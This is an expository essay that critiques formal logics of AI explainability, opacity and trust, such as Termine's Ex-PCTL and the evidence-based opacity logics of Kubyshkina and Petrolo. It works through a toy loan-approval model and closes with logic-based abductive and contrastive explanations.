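An applicant may find the checklist easy to follow and the points model baffling, even though the two agree on every input. ATCTL can't express this difference because its models contain a target and surrogates but no people. Termine's 2023 dissertation adds people in a larger logic, Ex-PCTL (Explanatory Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic). One of its operators expresses how transparent a model is to a given user, and another expresses a surrogate's explanatory power, a score that combines transparency with accuracy and trustworthiness.

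The motivation is sound because an explanation should be clearer than what it explains, and a model's clarity depends on the user. But the definition of transparency has a flaw that spoils the combined score. In the loan example, the surrogate "accept if x1" counts as more transparent than the target only to users who can access applicant 1000, the one applicant the surrogate gets wrong.

### Users, weights and scores

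A model of Ex-PCTL, which Termine calls a target-surrogate-users system, consists of a finite set of states, several Markov chains over those states, and a set of users. Each formula, rather than the model, specifies which chain explains (the surrogate) and which is explained (the target), so a Bayesian network can be the surrogate for a deep neural network in one formula and the target explained by a rule-based system in another.

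Each user u has an accessibility relation between states, which represents the user's ability to access them. Each user also has three weights, x, y and z, for how much transparency, accuracy and trustworthiness matter to them in an explanation. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. An auditor might give most of the weight to accuracy, while an applicant who wants a rough idea of how the bank decides might give most of it to transparency.

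The properties to explain are still PCTL formulas. Around them the logic puts these operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V^(i,u)≥h φ | model i has a transparency of at least h to user u for property φ |
| A^(i,j)≥h φ | surrogate i explains φ in target j with an accuracy of at least h |
| T^(i,j)≥h φ | surrogate i explains φ in target j with a trustworthiness of at least h |
| Ex^(i,j,u)≥h φ | surrogate i has an explanatory power of at least h for φ in target j, for user u |

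Transparency and explanatory power also have common and distributed versions for groups of users. The logic drops the groups of surrogates that Termine and colleagues included in ATCTL.

To find the transparency of model i to user u from a state s, one takes all the states where φ is true in i and asks what share of them the user can access from s:

V = |Sat_i(φ) ∩ R_u(s)| / |Sat_i(φ)|

Sat_i(φ) is the set of states where φ is true in model i, and R_u(s) is the set of states that u can access from s. If φ is not true in any state of the model, V is 1 by convention.

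Accuracy and trustworthiness are the two ATCTL scores, with the dissertation's convention for empty sets. Explanatory power then has two cases:

Ex = 0, if V_surrogate ≤ V_target

Ex = x · (V_surrogate − V_target) + y · accuracy + z · trustworthiness, otherwise

So the surrogate only has to be more transparent to the user than the target is. Termine thinks it would be unreasonable to demand full transparency. A surrogate that isn't more transparent than the target explains nothing to this user and scores 0, however accurate it is. Any surrogate therefore scores 0 for a user who can already access everything in the target, which seems right, since that user doesn't need one.

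Checking any of these formulas takes time polynomial in the number of states. To check a transparency formula, the algorithm finds the states that the user can access from each state and compares the fraction of them that have the property with the threshold.

The accuracy and trustworthiness parts of the score use only states that the chains surely reach from s, while the transparency part uses every state where φ is true, reachable or not. At a bank, what the models do with other applicants can therefore affect the transparency of an explanation given to one applicant, but not its accuracy.

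### The loan surrogate at input 1111

The loan models have 18 states: the 16 inputs, "accept" and "refuse". The property "surely accepted", written P=1 (⊤ U accept), is true at 8 states in the target, namely the seven inputs that the target accepts and "accept" itself. In the surrogate "accept if x1", it is true at 9 states, because it is also true at the input 1000.

Suppose the applicant is 1111, who has everything the bank could ask for, and the user's weights are 0.2 for transparency and 0.4 each for accuracy and trustworthiness. Both chains go from 1111 straight to "accept", so accuracy and trustworthiness are 1. Everything now depends on which states the user can access:

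| Accessible from 1111 | V of target | V of surrogate | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 and 1000 | 1/8 | 2/9 | 0.82 |
| 1111 and 1110 | 2/8 | 2/9 | 0 |

In the first row, the calculation is 0.2 × (2/9 − 1/8) + 0.4 + 0.4, or about 0.82. The surrogate wrongly accepts 1000, so this user can access two states where the surrogate surely accepts and only one where the target does. In the second row, both models accept both applicants. The surrogate has the same number of accessible states as the target but one more state in the denominator, so its calculated transparency is lower.

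The same thing happens with any other set of accessible states. If the user can access a of the target's 8 states but not 1000, the surrogate's transparency is a/9, which is at most a/8. If the user can also access 1000, it is (a + 1)/9, which is greater than a/8 when a is less than 8. The surrogate therefore has explanatory power at 1111 exactly when the user can access 1000, the applicant the surrogate is wrong about, and can't access all of the target's 8 states. The error doesn't lower the surrogate's accuracy, because neither chain goes from 1111 to 1000.

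Because the logic doesn't fix which model explains the other, one can also reverse the second row and measure how well the bank's opaque model explains the simple rule. The target is now the simple rule, which is more transparent than the opaque model by 1/36, and the explanatory power is 0.81. For this user, then, the opaque model is a good explanation of "accept if x1", even though that rule is no explanation of the opaque model.

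A rule can also gain transparency by wrongly leaving out a state that the user cannot access. The rule "accept if x1 and either x2 or x3" wrongly refuses 1001 and is right about everyone else, so the property is true at only 7 of the rule's states. For the user who can access 1111 and 1110, the rule's transparency is 2/7, compared with 2/8 for the target, and its explanatory power is 0.81.

### One relation for every model

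The checklist "x1 and at least one of the others", treated as a chain that decides in one step, is a surrogate without errors. It is certain to accept in the same states as the target, so the two transparencies are equal for every user and its explanatory power is 0. If the bank corrected its mistake about 1000 by replacing "accept if x1" with the checklist, the explanatory power for the user in the first row would fall from 0.82 to 0.

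This happens because each user has a single accessibility relation, which applies to all the models. Once the user and the starting state are fixed, transparency depends only on which states have the property. Two models that agree about those states are equally transparent, even if one is a four-line decision tree and the other is a network with a billion parameters. A surrogate can therefore be more transparent than its target only if the two disagree about which states have the property.

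An example from Termine's own discussion of opacity shows what the definition misses. A rule-based system for predicting colour blindness stores the rule that a male patient with a certain mutation on the X chromosome will be colour-blind. A neural network for the same task stores numerical weights, which usually have no meaning for a reader. If the two systems gave the same prediction for every patient and were modelled as one-step chains, they would be equally transparent to everybody under Ex-PCTL.

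This can't be what Termine intended. In the dissertation's informal account, transparency depends on both the system's structure and the user's abilities. The dissertation also describes the relations as defined over the states of the target and, "respectively, the surrogate models of interest", which could mean that each model has its own relation. But the formal definition gives each user only one relation, over the states that all the models share.

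The dissertation's worked example, about a physician and the schizophrenia classifier, has the same problem. Its stated explanatory power is 0.446, above the required 0.4. But in the corrected example, the surrogate and the target have the property in the same eight states, so the physician's transparency is 3/8 for both models and the explanatory power is 0.

The example has other problems too. Its average group weights should be 0.43, 0.27 and 0.30, not 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38. The published algorithm also multiplies the three weighted terms, whereas the definition adds them. Since the weights add up to 1, the product cannot exceed 1/27, so no surrogate could pass a threshold of 0.4.

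The highest scores are also suspicious. If transparency has any weight, an explanatory power of 1 requires a surrogate with a transparency of 1 and a target with a transparency of 0. The user can then access every state where the surrogate has the property and no state where the target has it. So a surrogate can score 1 only if it and the target never have the property in the same state.

One such case involves the property "is an applicant whom the model will surely accept", which leaves out the "accept" state, and a surrogate that refuses everybody. No state in this surrogate has the property, so its transparency is 1 by convention. Suppose applicant 0000 can access only their own state. The target refuses them, so the target's transparency is 0 out of 7. Neither model surely reaches a state with the property from 0000, so accuracy and trustworthiness are also 1 by convention. The surrogate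 therefore gets a perfect score of 1, although it is wrong about all seven applicants whom the bank accepts, while the checklist gets 0 despite being right about everyone.

### Access and indistinguishability

Transparency goes up when the user can access more states. Whether this makes sense depends on what "access" means. In epistemic logic, a link joins worlds that the agent can't tell apart, so more links mean more ignorance. Termine follows this convention in an earlier chapter of the dissertation, where an agent with a finer division of the states has more information. The Ex-PCTL chapter uses the same symbol for the user's relation and the same notation for the set of accessible states.

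Under the usual reading of the relation, transparency can increase when the user sees less. Ana, the clerk who sees only income and savings, can't tell 1111 from 1110, 1101 or 1100, so the target's transparency to her at 1111 is 4/8. If the bank also hides savings from her, she can't tell apart any of the eight applicants with proof of income. The target accepts seven of them, so its transparency to her rises to 7/8.

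Hiding one of the two features from Ana also raises the surrogate's explanatory power for her. When she sees both features, the surrogate's transparency is 4/9, below the target's 4/8, and the score is 0. When she sees only income, the surrogate's transparency is 8/9, above the target's 7/8, and the score is 0.80.

An older logic divides by a different number and avoids this. COGWED, which Chen, Primiero and colleagues (2016), in *A computationally grounded, weighted doxastic logic*, introduced, measures degrees of belief. In its simpler version, an agent's degree of belief in φ is the share of the accessible states where φ is true. The numerator is the same as in Ex-PCTL's transparency, but the denominator is the number of accessible states instead of the number of states with the property. For the target at 1111, with "surely accepted" as the property, the two ratios move in opposite directions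 as the user sees more:

| What the user can tell apart | Degree of belief (COGWED) | Transparency (Ex-PCTL) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8/18 | 1 |
| applicants with and without proof of income | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| also applicants with and without savings | 1 | 1/2 |
| everything | 1 | 1/8 |

In every row except the first, the user can also tell applicants from outcomes. Every model is fully transparent to a user who can't tell any states apart, and the target is about as opaque as possible to a user who can tell them all apart.

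Termine also objects that COGWED's simple ratio treats all accessible states as equally probable, when in many real situations they aren't. Chen and colleagues also defined a second version of COGWED, which uses the probability of eventually reaching the states instead of counting them. Transparency in Ex-PCTL goes back to counting, so the score is the same whether applicants like 1000 make up a third of the bank's customers or none of them.

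The group versions are reversed in the same way. Termine combines the users' relations exactly as for common knowledge (chains of links) and distributed knowledge (shared links only). Add Ben, who sees everything except savings, and suppose that he and Ana both have the weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4:

| User or group | Accessible from 1111 | V of target | V of surrogate | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
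| Ana | 4 inputs | 4/8 | 4/9 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 inputs | 2/8 | 2/9 | 0 |
| both, common | 8 inputs | 7/8 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| both, distributed | 1 input | 1/8 | 1/9 | 0 |

Common knowledge is harder to get than individual knowledge, but common transparency is easier to get than individual transparency, since a larger set of accessible states can only raise it. Here the surrogate explains nothing to Ana and nothing to Ben, but has a common explanatory power of 0.80 for the two of them. (The group formula mentions a common accuracy, which the dissertation never defines for a single surrogate. Its example uses ordinary accuracy, and so does the table.)

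Termine states a different reading, in which "the state s′ is accessible from s for u" means that u can get access to s′, and transparency measures the user's ability to do so. On this reading, a larger set of accessible states is an advantage, so a ratio that rises with the size of the set is reasonable. A user who can't tell any states apart is no longer a counterexample, because links between states don't represent confusing one with another.

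But if links mean access, the names of the group versions are swapped. Termine explains common knowledge as the information that all the members share, and distributed knowledge as what one could derive from the information each of them has. The states that all the members can access are the intersection, which the definition calls distributed. The states that at least one member can access are the union, which it calls common. In the dissertation's second scenario, two users can access the same 11 of the 16 states and a third can access only 7 of those. The "common" set has all 11 states, so the third user's poorer access doesn't affect common transparency.

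It also remains unclear whether a user can access a state of a model just by seeing what the model does with one application, or must also understand why the model does it. The dissertation lists the accessible states for each user but gives no method for finding them.

### What the weighted sum lets through

Even if we had a good measure of transparency, the way Ex-PCTL combines it with the other scores would be a problem. Termine says that a surrogate must be "sufficiently" accurate and trustworthy to explain anything, but the formula sets no minimum for either, so a large gain in transparency can make up for a total lack of accuracy and trustworthiness.

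A surrogate that accepts applicant 1000 and refuses everybody else is wrong about all eight applicants with proof of income, but it can still pass the dissertation's threshold of 0.4 for explanatory power. Suppose applicant 1000 can access two states, their own and "accept", and weights transparency at 0.6 and accuracy and trustworthiness at 0.2 each, as one of the dissertation's users does. In the surrogate, the property "surely accepted" is true at exactly these two states, so the surrogate's transparency is 1, compared with 1/8 for the target. Starting from 1000, the target surely refuses, so accuracy and trustworthiness are both 0. The explanatory power is therefore 0.6 × (1 − 1/8) = 0.525.

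Transparency contributes at most its weight x, so an explanation can't pass on transparency alone when the threshold is above x. With the earlier weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the same surrogate would score 0.175 and fail. But a user who cares a lot about transparency is probably someone who finds models hard to follow, and so is the least likely to notice that the explanation is false. The simplest remedy is to set separate minimums for accuracy and trustworthiness, and check them before considering explanatory power.

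The opposite problem arises when accuracy and trustworthiness are high. The score is 0 unless the surrogate is more transparent than the target, but with any gain in transparency, however small, it includes the accuracy and trustworthiness terms in full. For "accept if x1" at 1111, when there is a gain, it is between 1/72 and 7/72, depending on the user, and the score is between 0.803 and 0.819. A threshold of 0.4 or 0.7 therefore tests only whether there is a gain, and access to a single further state can decide that.

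If accuracy and trustworthiness are 1, the score jumps by 1 − x, so the jump is largest for the users who care least about transparency. For an auditor with a transparency weight of 0.1, a tiny change in a quantity that hardly matters to them raises the score from 0 to over 0.9.

One can defend the cut-off itself, because a surrogate that is no clearer than its target really doesn't explain it. But then a surrogate that is only slightly clearer should score only slightly above 0. A weighted geometric mean would do this:

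Ex = (V_surrogate − V_target)^x · accuracy^y · trustworthiness^z

With positive weights, this score is 0 if accuracy or trustworthiness is 0, and it approaches 0 as the gain in transparency does. The surrogate that accepts only 1000 gets 0. At 1111, the scores for "accept if x1" run from 0.43 for the smallest gain to 0.63 for the largest, so they at least distinguish between users. The published algorithm also multiplies, which makes it closer to this formula than to the definition, but it uses the weights as factors instead of exponents. The more serious problem remains, because the gain in transparency still comes from the surrogate's errors.

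### A separate relation for each user and model

The obvious repair is to give each user one accessibility relation per model. The definition would then compute the transparency of model i using R_(u,i)(s), the set of states of i that user u can access from s, and could otherwise stay as it is. The algorithm has to look up more relations, one for each pair of a user and a model, but it still runs in polynomial time.

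Now one can say that an applicant follows a rule better than a network. Suppose that, in the target, applicants can access only their own state, because all they ever see is the decision about themselves. In the surrogate they can access every state, because the rule is short enough to apply to anyone. With the original formula and the weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the scores are:

| Surrogate | Explanatory power at 1111 | Explanatory power at 1000 |
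|---|---|---|
| accept if x1 | 0.975 | 0.2 |
| x1 and at least one of the others | 0.975 | 1 |

These scores are much more sensible. The two rules score the same at 1111, where both give the right answer, and the checklist scores much higher at 1000. With a single relation that links applicants only to their own state, three of the four scores would be 0. The fourth, for "accept if x1" at 1000, would be 0.02, and this is the only case where the surrogate is wrong.

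With this repair, the relations are hard to specify, because somebody has to find out what each user can access in each model. *Should We Trust (X)AI* (2020), which proposes how to design experiments on explanations, calls a model simulatable when users can predict its output for a given input. An experimenter could test this by showing a user a series of applications, asking what the model will do with each, and counting as accessible the states where the user answers correctly. Transparency for "surely accepted" would then be the share of accepted applications that the user recognises as accepted.

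A user who says "accept" every time will recognise all the accepted applications, so the target will look fully transparent to them. The same user gets every applicant wrong for the property "surely refused", so an experimenter should measure transparency for both outcomes.

A user can also predict a model's decisions without understanding how it makes them. *Should We Trust (X)AI* distinguishes simulatability from transparency, which it defines as the user's ability to observe and understand all of a model's decision-making processes. For example, someone who has memorised the checklist can predict every decision of the points model without knowing that it uses points. But the paper also notes that full transparency can overwhelm people, so an explanation that only helps them predict decisions may be more useful.

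Another repair would keep the usual meaning of indistinguishability but define transparency as the share of the states with φ at which the user knows that φ. With income and savings visible, Ana would score 5/8 for the target and 1 for "accept if x1", which depends only on a feature she can see. A user who cannot tell any states apart would score 0 for both. This removes the reversal and needs only one relation, but it assumes that Ana already knows the target's decision rule, which she cannot know if the model is opaque. The checklist would also still be exactly as transparent as the target.

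Neither repair describes what happens when someone reads an explanation. Before reading it, the user has only the target's decisions, and afterwards the user also has the surrogate. Barrière, Maubert and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic*, study a logic that can express such changes, although they had security and fault diagnosis in mind. Their models have one indistinguishability relation for each way of observing a system. The operator Δ^o means that the agent now switches to way o, and with several agents, each has its own version of the operator. If "sees the target's decisions" and "reads the surrogate" are treated as two ways of observing, a formula could state that a user who switches from the first to the second will then know φ.

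The order and combination of observations can affect what a user learns. In an example from Barrière and colleagues, a user who stays at either of two security clearance levels never learns a certain secret. A user who starts at the first level can narrow the present state down to two candidates by remembering earlier observations. After switching to the second level, the user again sees two candidates. Only one state is in both pairs, and the secret is true in that state, so the user learns it. An applicant might likewise learn something from a surrogate and a handful of the target's decisions together that neither would reveal alone. Ex-PCTL can't represent this, because it scores the user's access to each model separately and then subtracts one score from the other.

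The switching operator adds little to the complexity of checking a formula. For agents without memory, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for the corresponding logics without the operator. For agents who remember everything, the known upper bound grows by a further exponential with each nested "knows that", and the operator doesn't raise this bound. Both problems are much harder than checking Ex-PCTL, which takes polynomial time. The logic also has no probabilities, and one would have to build the target and surrogate into a single system before a user could switch between them.

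The logic can't represent an explanation that gives the user a false belief. A switch of observation only rules out possibilities, and never the actual one, so whatever the user knows afterwards is true. But an applicant with input 1000 who reads "accept if x1" will wrongly conclude that the bank is going to accept them.

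## Opacity as missing knowledge, evidence or belief

Ex-PCTL measures transparency as a ratio of states, so it doesn't distinguish the points-based loan model from the equivalent checklist when both decide in one step. Another group of logics, also from Milan, describes opacity as what a person fails to know or believe about an algorithm. These logics are based on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, under which a process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all its "epistemically relevant elements".

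On this definition, a model can be opaque to an applicant and transparent to the engineer who built it. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that Humphreys means practical impossibility, which depends on a person's limited time, money and computing power. Zednik adds that different people need to know different elements, and that a network's learned parameters aren't the ones many of them need. Humphreys's definition doesn't specify which elements are relevant or what it takes to know them.

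Facchini and Termine distinguish three kinds of opacity in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, and Termine's dissertation adopts the division. Access opacity means that users can't work out what the parts of a system do, whether in the training data, the training procedure or the trained model. The owner may be hiding them, the user may lack the skills, or the system may be too complex. Link opacity means that scientists who use a model to study something learn too little from it about causes, mechanisms or laws. Semantic opacity means that users can't attach a suitable meaning to the information a model stores or the inferences it makes.

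Which kind of opacity matters depends on the user's purpose. Facchini and Termine give the example of a molecular biologist who finds a decision tree as opaque as a deep network, because neither shows how mutations lead to a disease. An applicant whose bank keeps its rule secret faces access opacity. Müller's *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls such opacity shallow, since the bank could justify the decision if it wanted to. Termine describes transparency as the dual of access opacity, so Ex-PCTL was not meant to cover the other two kinds.

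### Input, procedure and output

Kubyshkina and Petrolo fill both gaps in Humphreys's definition in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity* (2022). They take the relevant elements of an algorithm to be its input, procedure and output. They require "epistemic justification" instead of knowledge, following Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019), which interprets Humphreys's "does not know" in terms of justification. They want to exclude Edmund Gettier's lucky cases, in which a belief is justified and true but doesn't seem to be knowledge. An algorithm is then opaque to an agent who lacks epistemic justification for at least one of the three elements.

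Their example is a neural network for face recognition. It is opaque to a user who doesn't know which images its developers trained it on (input), or who doesn't know what a convolution is (procedure). It is also opaque to a user who knows that two pictures show the same face but gets the opposite answer from the network (output).

The logic has separate variables for inputs, procedures and outputs, and one operator for each:

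| Element | What the agent needs | Formula | True at world w if |
|---|---|---|---|
| input a | to know the input | Ka | a holds at every world in the model |
| procedure α | to have evidence for the procedure | □α | at least one piece of evidence at w contains only worlds where α holds |
| output p | to believe the output | Bp | in every scenario at w, p holds at all the worlds that its pieces of evidence share |

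The algorithm is opaque if ¬Ka ∨ ¬□α ∨ ¬Bp is true, that is, if the agent does not know a, does not have evidence for α, or does not believe p. The box means "has evidence for", not "necessarily", and "knows" means only that the agent is aware of the data, which may be incorrect.

The last column uses evidence models, which Kubyshkina and Petrolo borrow from Johan van Benthem and colleagues. A piece of evidence is represented by the set of worlds it leaves open. Each world has its own collection of pieces, which must include the set of all worlds and exclude the empty set. Pieces can contradict each other, meaning that they have no world in common. A scenario is a collection of pieces in which any finite number share a world, and to which no other piece can be added without breaking that condition. The agent believes what every scenario supports.

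The paper's transparent model has four worlds, w, v1, v2 and v3, and the only piece of evidence at w is the set of all four. The input, procedure and output hold everywhere, so the agent meets all three conditions.

In one of its opaque models, the agent at w has a further piece of evidence, {w, v1, v2}. The input holds everywhere, so the agent knows it. The procedure holds at w, v1 and v2, so the further piece is evidence for it. The output holds only at w, v1 and v3. The agent's two pieces of evidence form a single scenario and share the worlds w, v1 and v2. Because the output fails at v2, the agent doesn't believe it, even though it is true at w. The algorithm is therefore opaque.

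This logic can distinguish the points model from the checklist, because two procedures can have different variables even if they always give the same output. A clerk who has read only the checklist can have evidence for the checklist but not for the points model.

The evidence condition is easy to meet, though, because one supporting piece of evidence is enough, even if other pieces count against the procedure. An agent can therefore have evidence both for and against a procedure. Kubyshkina and Petrolo accept this because a procedure may be applicable in one context and not in another. But a clerk who has heard one rumour that the bank uses points, and seen ten documents that contradict it, also has "evidence for the procedure".

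### Two clerks and a wrong output

The output condition causes more trouble. Suppose the bank's model wrongly classifies applicant 1100 as someone who will repay. A trainee and an experienced loan officer can both see the application and the model's full rule. The trainee believes the output, but the officer rightly rejects it, having heard that the applicant's employer is about to close.

To model this, let the input and the procedure hold at all four worlds (w, v1, v2 and v3) and the output only at v1 and v2. The actual world is w, so the output is actually false. Both agents have the set of all worlds as evidence. The trainee also has {v1, v2}, and the officer also has {w, v3}. Both know the input and have evidence for the procedure, but only the trainee believes the output, so the algorithm is transparent to the trainee and opaque to the officer.

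The verdict on the trainee is defensible, since a person can understand exactly how a model works and still be wrong about the world. The verdict on the officer is hard to accept, because she understands the model as well as the trainee does and knows more about the applicant. If she shares her evidence about an employer with him, he has one scenario for the output and one against it, and he stops believing the output. The algorithm then becomes opaque to him because he has learned something true.

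The trainee's belief may lack epistemic justification, but it is more than a hunch, because in this logic all the agent's scenarios have to support a belief. Even a justified belief can be false. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends computational reliabilism, which bases justification on the reliability of the algorithm. On this view, if a model is right 99 times out of 100, its record supports belief in the one wrong output as much as in the others.

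The officer can justify the claim that the rule classes 1100 as someone who will repay, but she can't justify the claim that the applicant will repay, and shouldn't be able to. Kubyshkina and Petrolo require justification of the second kind of claim, as their example of the user who knows that the network is wrong about two faces shows. So their reading of "epistemic justification" doesn't answer the objection.

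They include the condition so that users can compare the output with their existing beliefs. A surprising output is often a good reason to ask how a model works, but the officer already knows how this one works. A narrower notion of opacity, described in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026), avoids the problem. It defines opacity as the inability to survey, in time, the steps from a known input to a known output. The officer can survey those steps, whatever she thinks of the result.

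### Degrees, other people and surrogates

The 2022 logic has no degrees of opacity, so a user who lacks one detail of the procedure gets the same verdict as a user who knows nothing about it. It also has only one agent, so a single model can't compare an applicant with a clerk or describe what a group knows.

It also cannot state that one algorithm imitates another. One could represent reading a surrogate as gaining evidence, but new evidence never changes whether the agent knows the input, because this depends only on the set of worlds. New evidence also never removes evidence the agent already has for a procedure. A misleading surrogate could therefore change the user's belief in the output but never make the target's procedure opaque.

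Kubyshkina and Petrolo define when formulas are true but leave a proof system for them to future work, along with a proof that the system is complete, meaning that it can derive every valid formula. They also suggest a version in justification logic, whose formulas name the reasons for a belief.

### A version for classifiers

A year later, in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023) acknowledged two limitations of the first logic. Its conditions on input and output were too idealised, and it did not connect an algorithm's input, procedure and output. Their new version applies to trained classifiers and uses first-order logic, which can describe individual data points and their features. The training data, which the face-recognition example counted as input, now belong to the procedure, and the input consists of the items to classify.

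| Element | 2022 condition | 2023 condition |
|---|---|---|
| input | the agent knows the data | the agent doesn't rule out that the items have the features they really have |
| procedure | the agent has evidence for the procedure | for every possible item, the agent has evidence of a process that uses its features to reach a verdict |
| output | the agent believes the output | the agent doesn't disbelieve the result of that process |

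The example is a classifier that picks out photos of dogs by head shape, nose shape and whisker length. The input is a photo of a cat whose head matches the standard for dogs but whose nose and whiskers don't. A user who is sure that a cat's head can't look like a dog's fails the input condition. A user who has evidence about how the classifier handles this photo, but not about how it would handle a wolf, fails the procedure condition. A user who disbelieves the classifier when it labels the cat a dog fails the output condition.

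The loan officer is in the same position as this last user, so the classifier is still opaque to her and still transparent to the trainee. The formula itself would allow a better answer, because it concerns a process that links an item, its features and a verdict, and the officer can believe that the process leads to "will repay" without believing that the applicant will repay. However, Petrolo and colleagues explain their example by the conflict between the label and the user's belief about the animal.

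A user can also meet the weaker conditions through ignorance. A user who has never thought about the features rules nothing out, and a user with no opinion about the result doesn't disbelieve it, so both conditions are met. Only the procedure condition requires the user to have learned anything. Petrolo and colleagues say that a user who is unaware that head shape matters fails the input condition, but in the formal model such a user fails only if they positively exclude the correct match.

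The definition of opacity also mistakenly requires a failure for every item in the input, when a failure for one should be enough. Suppose a user submits two photos, understands the procedure, and disbelieves only one of the results. This user lacks justification for the output as a whole, yet the classifier is not opaque under the formula. The 2023 paper again leaves the proof system and its completeness to future work.

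### Trust based on tests

People who can't find out how a model works can still examine its past outputs. Kubyshkina and Primiero (2024), in *A possible worlds semantics for trustworthy non-deterministic computations*, develop a logic for this with a theoretical model of expected probabilities and an empirical model of observed runs. They evaluate trustworthiness on a combination of the two. As in the proof system TPTND, a process is trustworthy for a given output if the observed frequency is close enough to the expected one. They prove that their semantics matches TPTND.

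Their example is a program that simulates a die. In 18 runs it gives "3" three times, "1" once and "5" eight times. A fair die should show each face about three times, so they suggest that one could trust the program for "3" but not for "1" or "5". The verdict on "1" depends on a strict threshold, because a fair die shows a given face at most once in 18 throws about 17% of the time, and a test with the usual 5% error rate would not reject that result. Eight or more fives come up only about 0.5% of the time.

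In the same year, *Prior to Trust*, by Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, distinguished two senses of trust. An agent trusts₁ a system if the agent has evidence that the system behaves as the agent expects. The agent trusts₂ the system if, in addition, its output is compatible with the agent's prior beliefs. Suppose a classifier with a good record labels both a wolf and a Siberian husky as wolves. Someone who knows little about dogs trusts it in both senses. A dog trainer still trusts₁ the classifier, since one error doesn't spoil its record, but recognises the husky and so doesn't trust₂ the classifier for this output.

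This describes the loan officer much better than opacity does. She can accept the model's record and reject one of its outputs, and neither implies that she doesn't understand the rule. But trust₂ doesn't indicate whether an output is correct. The trainee trusts₂ the mistake because he knows too little to object.

Petrolo and colleagues compare trust₁ to frequentist statistics, which works with frequencies in repeated trials, and trust₂ to Bayesian statistics, which also uses prior degrees of belief. The Bayesian comparison is loose, since their definition depends only on whether an output is compatible with the agent's background. If a trainer is 60% sure that the animal is a husky, it is unclear whether the output counts as compatible. Petrolo and colleagues, too, leave the formal framework for later work.

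The work on trust has since gone further than the work on opacity. *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations*, which introduced TPTND, came out in a journal version in 2025, and *A logic for reasoning about (negative) trust under uncertainty* (Doneda, Genco and Primiero, 2025) presented a further logic of trust in September of that year. The project's publication list, the University of Milan's *Books and Edited Volumes*, runs to 2025 and lists both opacity papers only as workshop papers. Petrolo has continued with the philosophical side. The programme of the University of Milan's *final research meeting* (2025) includes a talk by Naibo and Petrolo that compares algorithms with machine-learning systems as objects of knowledge.

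## Reasons that guarantee a decision

A clerk who understands the bank's rule may still have to tell an applicant which facts determined the decision. Formal explainability, also called logic-based explainability, provides a small set of the applicant's features and a proof that these features guarantee the target's decision, whatever values the other features take. Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche started this work in 2018, and Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva started it independently in 2019. Their methods analyze the target directly instead of using a surrogate, so they need a full description of the target, not just its answers to queries.

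### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Suppose a classifier κ gives input v the decision c. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls a set X of features a weak abductive explanation if

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = c

This means that every input with the same values as v on the features in X gets the decision c. An abductive explanation is a weak abductive explanation that loses this guarantee if any of its features is removed. It is also called a "prime implicant explanation" or a "sufficient reason".

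A contrastive explanation is about how the decision could have been different. A set Y is a weak contrastive explanation if

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

so changing only features in Y can change the decision. A contrastive explanation is, again, a weak one with no feature to spare. For the bank's target, x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4), three applicants get these explanations:

| Applicant | Decision | Abductive | Contrastive |
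|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | accept | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3}, {x1, x4} | {x1}, {x2, x3, x4} |
| 1000 | refuse | {x2, x3, x4} | {x2}, {x3}, {x4} |
| 0000 | refuse | {x1}, {x2, x3, x4} | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3}, {x1, x4} |

The surrogate "accept if x1" misleads applicant 1000, who now gets a correct answer. The target refuses the application because the applicant has no savings, no guarantor and no long employment, and any one of these would have changed the decision.

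An abductive explanation contains no feature that one could drop, but it may not be the shortest abductive explanation of the decision. Applicant 0000 has one with a single feature and another with three.

Both definitions depend only on the decision each input gets. The points model and the checklist agree on all 16 inputs, so they have the same explanations for every applicant. An abductive explanation therefore shows what guarantees a decision, but not the steps the target takes to reach it.

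### How each kind determines the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any element would leave some set in the collection unhit. The abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its abductive explanations. For the input 1111, the contrastive explanations are {x1} and {x2, x3, x4}. A minimal set that hits both contains x1 and one of the other three features, so the abductive explanations are {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x1, x4}. The minimal hitting sets of these three are {x1} and {x2, x3, x4}, which are the contrastive explanations.

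To see why, suppose that X guarantees the decision but shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. Altering only features in Y could then change the decision while every feature in X kept its value, which contradicts the guarantee. X must therefore share a feature with every contrastive explanation. Conversely, if X does so, the features outside X don't include a complete contrastive explanation. Changing those features can't change the decision, so X guarantees it.

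A feature belongs to some abductive explanation if and only if it belongs to some contrastive one. A bank that wants to check that an applicant's gender played no role in a decision can therefore use whichever kind of explanation is easier to compute. According to Marques-Silva, this check takes polynomial time for decision trees but is much harder for random forests and neural networks.

### Computing an explanation

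The standard method uses a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. To find one abductive explanation:

1. Fix every feature at the applicant's value.
2. Free one feature, and ask the solver for an input that matches the applicant on the features still fixed but gets a different decision.
3. If the solver finds one, fix the feature again. If not, leave it free.
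4. Do the same for each remaining feature. Those still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation.

For the input 1111, with features tested in the order x1, x2, x3, x4, the solver first returns the counterexample 0111, so x1 stays. It finds no counterexample to freeing x2 and then x3. Freeing x4 as well would allow the counterexample 1000, so x4 stays and the result is {x1, x4}. Testing the features in reverse order gives {x1, x2}.

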